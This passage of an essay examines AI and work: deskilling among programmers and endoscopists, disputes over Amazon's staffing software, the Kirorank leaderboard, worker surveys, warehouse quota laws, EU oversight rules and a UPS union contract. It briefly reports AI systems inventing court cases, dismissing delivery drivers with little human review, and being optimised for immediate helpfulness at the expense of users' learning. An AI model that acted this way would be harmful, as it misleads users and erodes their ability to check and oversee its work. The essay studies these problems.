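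Participants took the Trio quiz right after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what they would remember months later. A better model might not have helped them learn, since this one could already write the correct code. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with coding agents, because people who use a chat assistant at least have to think about what to ask.

An employer may not notice that a junior programmer is failing to learn. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, Yao (2026) points out that two people can produce the same work with AI even if only one of them has built up the skill. A supervised test without AI would tell them apart. Supervision matters because people may use AI even when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next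 pilot despite stricter warnings. A company that asked its juniors to practise without AI might have the same problem.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) treats this kind of loss as a form of misalignment, because a system that developers optimise for immediate helpfulness may leave its users less capable in the long run. The Trio assistant gave finished code to the people who asked for it, but they then knew too little about Trio to check the code.

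### Skilled people who lose track

Workers who have kept a skill can still fail to use it in a given case. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* analyses 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 49.9% of patients during their first three procedures of the day but 39.9% during later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day.

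Doctors don't lose a skill between morning and afternoon, and ordinary tiredness should have lowered both rates. The researchers attribute the result to repeated alerts wearing down doctors' attention. If so, these doctors need fewer false alarms or shorter patient lists, and more training would help little.

Programmers can also lose track of code because they didn't write it. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh. All but one had accepted AI-written code that turned out to have a subtle bug, and 93.1% said that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards. Most programmers have probably accepted a bug from a human colleague too, so the first figure is less alarming than it sounds.

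A more useful finding is that senior developers didn't understand the AI's code any better than junior ones. Developers understood code if they had written it themselves or if it followed conventions their team shared. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers who become distant from the code they review find it hard to fix even simple faults. This weakens any rule that requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes, because they may be the most skilled people in the company and still know less about a particular change than the junior developer who asked the AI for it.

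### Knowing the field and knowing how to code

If agents write most of the code, people may need a different kind of knowledge. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she specifies exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must follow and notices when it breaks one.

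Claude also judged whether users achieved their goals, looking for firm evidence such as passing tests. By this measure, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, and users at intermediate level and above succeeded in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices went on to succeed 4% of the time, compared with 15% for experts. Novices were also much more likely to give up without producing any code.

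Occupation mattered less than expertise. In sessions that produced code, software workers succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Most of the benefit of expertise came from moving from novice to intermediate, so people seem to need a working knowledge of their field more than mastery.

The analysis compared similar kinds of task, but Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. Correcting Claude made a user look more expert and may also have made the session more likely to succeed. The results are also weak evidence about silent defects, since a program that passes its tests can count as a success. Coding skill did help people fix such defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. The accountant may be the best person to notice a wrong balance, but a programmer may be needed to find a security hole that never affects the balance.

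### When a skill can safely lapse

People have let many skills go without much harm. Few office workers, for example, can do long division quickly. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) accepts that people can rely on calculators and robot vacuum cleaners, but argues that they should keep certain fundamental skills. One of its examples of misplaced reliance is a student who relies on a language model to write their first academic essay.

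The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah emphasises how much people already depend on one another. His *Atlantic* essay, excerpted by Bownds (2025) in *The Age of De-Skilling*, uses the old example of a pencil, which nobody can make alone because it takes the skills of foresters, miners, chemists and others. A programmer who can't do everything an agent does is no worse off than a forester who knows nothing about graphite.

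In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to the Polish endoscopists. If AI reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort scanning for them and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what to do about what they find. They call this "skill reallocation" and argue that it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities they need when the AI is unavailable, working badly or misleading. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors stressed that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses.

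Patients could benefit even while doctors' unaided skills decline. In a conference study reported by HMP Global Learning Network, 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between six months and three years after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. Other things may also have changed between the two periods. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

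These arguments hold only if someone or something else can still detect the errors. A shopkeeper who can't do long division will notice if a calculator gives the price of a loaf of bread as £400, and can check a doubtful sum on another machine. The pencil maker's customers will notice if the pencil doesn't write. A programmer can safely forget where the brackets go, because the program won't run if one is missing. But a billing program that ignores refunds will run, so somebody has to know how to test for that.

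The backup also has to catch the errors the AI makes. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that AI's benefit is smaller or less consistent for sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancerous. A second letter, printed alongside the one on skill reallocation, warns that doctors may start looking for the AI's marks instead of for polyps. If they do, nobody will be looking for the lesions the AI doesn't mark. A second AI system would help only if it didn't miss the same lesions.

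Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule practice with the AI off, much as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. A hospital that measured only its results with AI might see them improve every year and not notice that its doctors were becoming less able to work without it.

A backup can also disappear gradually. Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of plant operators also applies to a software company that lets its junior engineers rely on AI agents because its senior engineers can still find the faults. When the senior engineers retire, the company will need juniors who have learned to find faults themselves, or another reliable way to find them.

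## Whether workers can overrule or change the system

A worker who recognises a bad decision still needs the power to stop it. In early 2026, managers at some of Amazon's American warehouses could overrule the company's new staffing software. They rejected its advice so often that Amazon's planners proposed limiting how far managers could depart from it. Business Insider reported on the software in June and the dispute in July, using internal documents and Slack messages.

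### Amazon's staffing software

Warehouse supervisors have traditionally relied on experience to decide whether to move workers when packages pile up in one area and run low in another. Amazon's tool, Full Facility Load Balancing, rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers who should move somewhere busier. The pilot focused on the stage where workers load packages into outbound carts, according to *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (Drecksler, 2026).

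According to projections in the documents, the tool could save nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, which suggests that most of the savings would come from paying people for fewer hours. Amazon called the figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

Some managers thought the software lacked information they had on the warehouse floor. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) reports complaints that the software recommended cutting staff after a brief slowdown, pulled people away from urgent areas and left packages circulating through the building. One manager asked whether the software understood that Henry, who is six foot three and weighs 250 pounds, is "way better at chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67 and under five foot.

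IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the July report, describes how some managers got around the software by asking engineers to turn off the automatic controls. According to Amazon's documents, some warehouses also kept too many staff, exploited loopholes or edited time records to hide hours. Soon after Amazon first tested a version that enforced its decisions, one manager told the product team to switch it off immediately and promised to explain later, and a product manager agreed within minutes.

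Amazon's planners concluded that advice alone wouldn't change what managers did. "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," they wrote in one document. They proposed limiting how far managers could depart from the software's recommendations, and they listed fewer manual interventions as one measure of success.

Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of its July story was wrong. It said it was testing the tools at a few American sites to give managers better information, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. It also said that the quotations about enforcement came from an early planning document, and that the Slack messages came from a few managers in a channel for feedback on the pilot.

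The reply is fair about the messages, since people post in a feedback channel when something goes wrong, and their complaints can't show how often the software was right. Amazon also turned enforcement off when a manager objected. But according to Drecksler, Amazon aimed to bring the tool to every North American fulfilment centre with robots by the end of the year, so the planners had more than a small experiment in mind. Their documents show what they wanted to do, and Amazon may eventually do something different.

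### Overrides as corrections and as noise

Suppose the software recommends three people for a loading area, but the manager keeps five after seeing a late lorry pull in. The software has no data on lorries. Ten minutes later, a surge of packages keeps all five people busy. The override corrected the software's recommendation, and Amazon could use it to improve the software by adding data on lorry arrivals.

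Suppose no packages arrive and two of the five workers stand idle. The manager kept them because Amazon judges her on her own area's output, and anyone she gives up will improve another manager's figures. Some Amazon managers did want to keep extra people to protect their area's productivity. An override like this contains no information about lorries or packages, so training the software on it would teach it to overstaff.

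Amazon's planners also saw overrides as a problem because, they wrote, they couldn't properly measure the software's accuracy without enforcement. BGR similarly reports that the constant overrides seemed to keep the system from working properly. If the manager keeps five people, nobody finds out whether three would have been enough. Amazon can't solve this by comparing the times managers followed the software with the times they didn't, because managers are more likely to intervene when something unusual is happening.

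But Amazon could measure accuracy without taking the decision away from managers altogether. It could settle some disagreements at random and compare the results. In a month with 200 disputes, it might follow the software in 100 and the managers in the other 100, with a stop button for emergencies. If far more packages went out late when Amazon followed the software, the managers must have known something the software didn't account for. If lateness was about the same and the software's decisions used fewer people, the managers had been overstaffing.

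In 2019, Amazon told managers at one warehouse to rely on AutoFlow, a program whose staffing recommendations changed every 15 minutes, according to BloombergQuint. The managers could override it if they saw something wrong, but were mostly supposed to leave it alone. The head of the shipping department recalled the message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it." He believed his team would have done better than the software, and he found the instruction hard to accept.

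Those managers adapted by holding back their own judgement so that the software's mistakes could be used to improve it. That may be reasonable for a few weeks, if somebody actually studies the mistakes. AutoFlow at first overreacted to modest changes, and seven years later managers were still saying the same about Amazon's newer software. Either the problem is hard or the developers of the newer software didn't learn from AutoFlow's mistakes.

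Counting manual interventions would not help Amazon tell good software from bad, because the count falls both when better recommendations give managers less reason to object and when managers lose the ability to object. An employer that wanted to learn from overrides would record the reason for each one and track how many led to a change in the software.

The workers the software moves around have even less say than their managers. Someone sent to a new station twice in an hour can't override the instruction. She may benefit when a manager hides a few hours, since more people share the work, but only when her interests match the manager's. Amazon has relied on managers as a safeguard before. When its software issued dismissal notices to warehouse workers who missed productivity targets, the company pointed out that managers could intervene, according to CBS News. If Amazon limits managers'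 power to overrule its staffing software, workers also lose that indirect protection.

### The AI leaderboard at Amazon

Amazon's software engineers faced pressure to use AI. An internal leaderboard called Kirorank ranked staff by their activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI platform for developers. Some employees raised their rank by having AI agents do pointless tasks. This is known as tokenmaxxing, after tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and that companies pay for.

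Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that several Amazon employees told the *Financial Times* they feared managers were watching their token counts, even though the company had said the counts wouldn't affect performance reviews. One described "so much pressure" to use the tools. At Meta, an employee built a similar leaderboard of token use for about 85,000 workers, who used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million each on average. Nobody could tell from the total how many of those tokens were useful.

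*Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amazon closed the Kirorank leaderboard in May 2026. The company said that it had never been a formal or approved tool. But developers were also under pressure from a company target for more than 80% of them to use AI every week, which Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*.

The engineers who ran pointless tasks had adapted to the way Amazon measured their AI use. The tasks raised Amazon's computing bill without improving the engineers' work, but on the leaderboard they would have looked like growing enthusiasm for AI. An engineer who tried Kiro, found that it didn't help and stopped using it would have given Amazon more useful information but ranked near the bottom.

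In October 2026, Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers to make room for reports that AI tools aren't helping. The accompanying memo, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), calls usage metrics "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. It says that if current AI tools don't benefit an engineer's work, "that is a finding, not a failing", and that the engineer should document the reasons, share them with colleagues and take them to a manager.

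However, the memo defends the metrics. It argues that they have correlated well with the outputs Amazon cares about, and that people who aren't adopting AI or raising their output figures are falling behind. It says engineers can use the metrics, "with care and judgement", when thinking about their careers. It also says managers should look at the lowest tenth of users to understand why they use AI so little, and at the highest tenth to check that their results have improved too.

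Checking on both the heaviest and lightest AI users is better than rewarding whoever uses the most tokens. A manager might discover that a heavy user is running agents for show, or that a light user maintains an old system the agents can't handle. But some people will be in the lowest tenth even if everyone uses AI sensibly, and they will have to explain themselves. An engineer who expects that conversation might run a few more prompts each week to avoid it.

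The correlation between usage and output may also be weaker evidence than it looks. Productive engineers may use more of every tool. If Amazon counts code changes as output, agents that generate more code will raise both usage and output, whether or not customers benefit. Once engineers know that managers look at usage figures, some will raise their usage without doing anything else differently, which should weaken the correlation.

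The guideline could give engineers real influence over the tools, because Amazon both develops and deploys Kiro. A report that an agent fails on a particular kind of code could go straight to the people able to fix it. The memo promises better metrics over time, but it doesn't commit Amazon to changing a tool when enough engineers report the same fault. As Tilo notes, it also doesn't make clear whether usage counts in formal reviews and promotions.

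Amazon employees have also tried collectively to influence how the company uses AI. More than 1,000 of them signed the *AI Open Letter* from Amazon Employees for Climate Justice to ask the chief executive and his senior team to roll out AI more responsibly. The letter can embarrass Amazon, but the company has no obligation to act on it.

### What workers want from AI

Surveys are a way to learn what workers want without waiting for them to complain. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers what an AI system should be like for tasks they knew well, and asked 197 developers what they would aim for when designing one. The survey covered 171 tasks and 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as imaginative or practical.

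Workers tended to want AI that was straightforward, tolerant and practical, while developers put more emphasis on making it polite, strict and imaginative. Both groups wanted systems that adjusted to the individual. The difference over politeness matters for oversight because a polite system in this survey is one that may soften the truth. A reviewer would be better served by an agent that tells her bluntly that its change might break the payment system.

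The study also found that workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom. Employers who automate whatever AI does well could therefore take away tasks that workers enjoy, even if the AI has every trait those workers asked for.

The researchers recruited both groups through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants. The developers hadn't necessarily built any of the systems the workers used. Each developer rated ten tasks from a list covering 22 occupations, so a software engineer might have been guessing what a good AI for legal research would be like. The survey therefore shows that the two groups have different ideas about good AI. To show that deployed systems suit workers badly, researchers would have to examine the systems.

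De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, tried to connect the same survey to real harm. They concluded that 83% of workplace AI incidents stem from a mismatch between how the AI behaved and what workers wanted. Their abstract mentions 1,524 reports of incidents, but the percentage refers to a much smaller number, which they reached by filtering a public database built mostly from news stories:

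- **All AI incidents in the database:** 1,256
- **Incidents at work:** 286
- **Incidents involving tasks from the survey:** 214
- **Incidents they attributed to a mismatch:** 179, or 83.6% of the 214

GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, classified each incident by reading the news coverage and judging whether the AI had shown a trait that workers didn't want. In the legal incidents, for example, the AI was often "imaginative" and invented court cases, while lawyers wanted it to be practical. GPT-5 then judged whether the incident would still have happened if the AI had shown the opposite trait.

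Two researchers checked samples of 100 incidents and agreed closely with GPT-5. Their agreement is good evidence that people would read the articles in much the same way, but weaker evidence that the mismatch caused the incident, because a news story rarely contains enough information to work out what a different system would have done. The researchers also judged the cause by reviewing GPT-5's answers instead of first writing their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

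In the most common mismatch, which accounted for 58.8% of the mismatched tasks, the AI was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". Nearly any mistake by an AI system could count as a lack of precision, and few people want an imprecise assistant. So a large part of the 83% may mean only that AI systems caused incidents by getting things wrong. The database also leaves out systems that worked without incident. If 83% of those also had some mismatch with workers' preferences, mismatches would not predict harm.

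De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers, although their counts, 293 of 378, come to nearly 78%. They based this attribution on whether the developers they surveyed preferred the trait that caused the trouble. Those developers hadn't built the systems being assessed, so the figure can't establish who was at fault. The method also gives little consideration to deployers, who may have bought a sound system and used it badly.

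One of the study's cases shows why it matters whose preferences researchers count. Amazon's software for Flex, its service for freelance delivery drivers, dismissed drivers with little human involvement and penalised them for delays caused by traffic or weather. The study compares this software with what human resources staff wanted, a system that could explain its decisions, but leaves out the preferences of the drivers who lost their work.

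Lee and colleagues address workers' power more directly because they interviewed 16 people about systems their employers had already deployed. They found that AI played three roles. It was an assistant when it advised a doctor who made the final decision, and an arbiter when it rejected a loan application and a banker had to explain the rejection. It was a manager when it directed people's work or made a recommendation that everyone expected them to follow.

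Workers' needs depended on their role. The doctors needed ways to check the AI's advice, the bankers needed reasons they could pass on to customers and alternatives to offer, and workers directed by AI needed to be able to inspect and dispute its pattern of decisions over time. Many still had to answer for decisions after much of the power to make them had passed to the AI, a problem that Lee and colleagues call "accountability-authority asymmetry".

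If Amazon enforced its software's staffing decisions but still blamed warehouse managers when packages went out late, the managers would be responsible for decisions they couldn't change. Some of their resistance may have been an attempt to avoid this. Sixteen interviews can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that an employer could fix it by giving managers back the decision or by no longer holding them responsible for it.

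### Warehouse quota laws

Workers who can't persuade an employer may be able to rely on the law. California's warehouse quota law, known as AB 701, took effect in 2022, and New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon later passed similar ones. AB 701 applies to employers with at least 100 workers in one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. It gives workers several rights:

- The employer must describe each quota in writing, including any penalty for missing it.
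- Workers don't have to meet a quota that prevents them from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety law.
- Workers who think a quota has done this can ask for the last 90 days of data on their own speed.
- If the employer punishes someone within 90 days of such a request, the law presumes that it was retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise.

These rights make a target easier to dispute. A picker who knows her hourly target can show that a trip to a distant toilet would put her below it, instead of only saying that she always feels behind.

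In 2024, California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, where it had failed to give workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed. It said that it had no fixed quotas and assessed individuals over a long period against the whole site's performance. The commissioner thought the law was meant to prevent exactly this kind of comparison with colleagues.

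The fine shows that a regulator can treat a standard as a quota even when the employer doesn't call it one, but it isn't evidence that anyone now works more slowly. To find out, researchers would need to compare speeds or injuries at similar warehouses in states with and without such a law, before and after it took effect.

AB 701 also sets no general limit on how fast employers can make people work. A target can leave time for breaks and still be high enough to hurt people's backs. A worker challenging such a target would have to show that it conflicts with safety law. AB 701 also does little to help workers whom staffing software keeps moving between stations, because it regulates how much work an employer demands, not how software assigns it.

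### European rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for over-reliance on its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

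Many systems for managing workers count as high-risk, including those that make decisions about promotion or dismissal, or that monitor and evaluate performance. Software that assigns tasks also counts if it bases the assignments on people's behaviour or personal traits. If Amazon used a tool like its own in Europe, a version that moved workers only according to package volumes might not count as high-risk, unless it also evaluated their performance. Oddly, it would probably become high-risk if the developers responded to the complaint about Henry and Henrietta by making it account for what each worker was good at.

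Employers don't yet have to comply with these duties. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for workplace systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The EU has banned AI that infers workers' emotions since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. A European version of Burger King's headset could probably legally count how often staff say "thank you", but it might break the law if it judged from their voices whether they sounded cheerful.

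Even when Article 14 applies, it will protect the ability to overrule a system more than the person who overrules it. A company could train its managers to override the system and then mark them down for doing it too often. That might breach the requirement to give overseers authority and support, but the Act doesn't explicitly prohibit it.

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise people's work through apps, such as food delivery and ride-hailing services. It gave national governments until 2 December 2026 to put its rules into their own law. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, with the authority to override them, and may not dismiss or discipline those staff for doing that job. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can demand written reasons and a review, and the platform has two weeks to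 reply.

These rules would have given the Flex drivers much of what they lacked. The directive also creates a rare legal duty to adapt the software itself. Workers' representatives can take part in an evaluation of the automated systems at least every two years, and if the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must take steps that may include changing or withdrawing a system.

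The deadline has only just passed, so it is too early to judge how well the directive works. Much will depend on what national authorities accept as enough staff. A platform could employ one person to approve 1,000 suspensions a day, who would be no better able to catch mistakes than Doctorow's radiologist. The directive also doesn't cover most warehouse and restaurant workers, because their employers aren't platforms.

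### A union contract at UPS

Unions can sometimes change a system that the law does not restrict. The American delivery company UPS had begun fitting vehicles with driver-facing cameras. Its drivers objected, and in 2023 their union, the Teamsters, negotiated a five-year contract that prohibited such cameras. Earlier contracts had limited the company's power to dismiss drivers solely on evidence from its satellite tracking, except in cases of dishonesty.

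The ban on cameras removes part of the system, so drivers no longer have to adapt to that part. The limit on dismissals leaves the tracking in place but requires managers to have other evidence before they fire someone. A driver whose route data look bad has a chance to explain, for example, that a road was closed.

The drivers won the camera ban because a strike could have badly hurt UPS. The contract covered about 340,000 workers, who had voted overwhelmingly to allow one if negotiations failed. UPS may also have found cameras easier to give up than tracking, which it uses to plan routes. The contract didn't stop UPS from measuring drivers' work.

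Amazon's van drivers work under the cameras that Doctorow describes, but most of them are employed by small delivery contractors. Amazon maintains that it isn't their employer and so has no duty to bargain with them. The contractors didn't design the cameras and can't change Amazon's rules about them.
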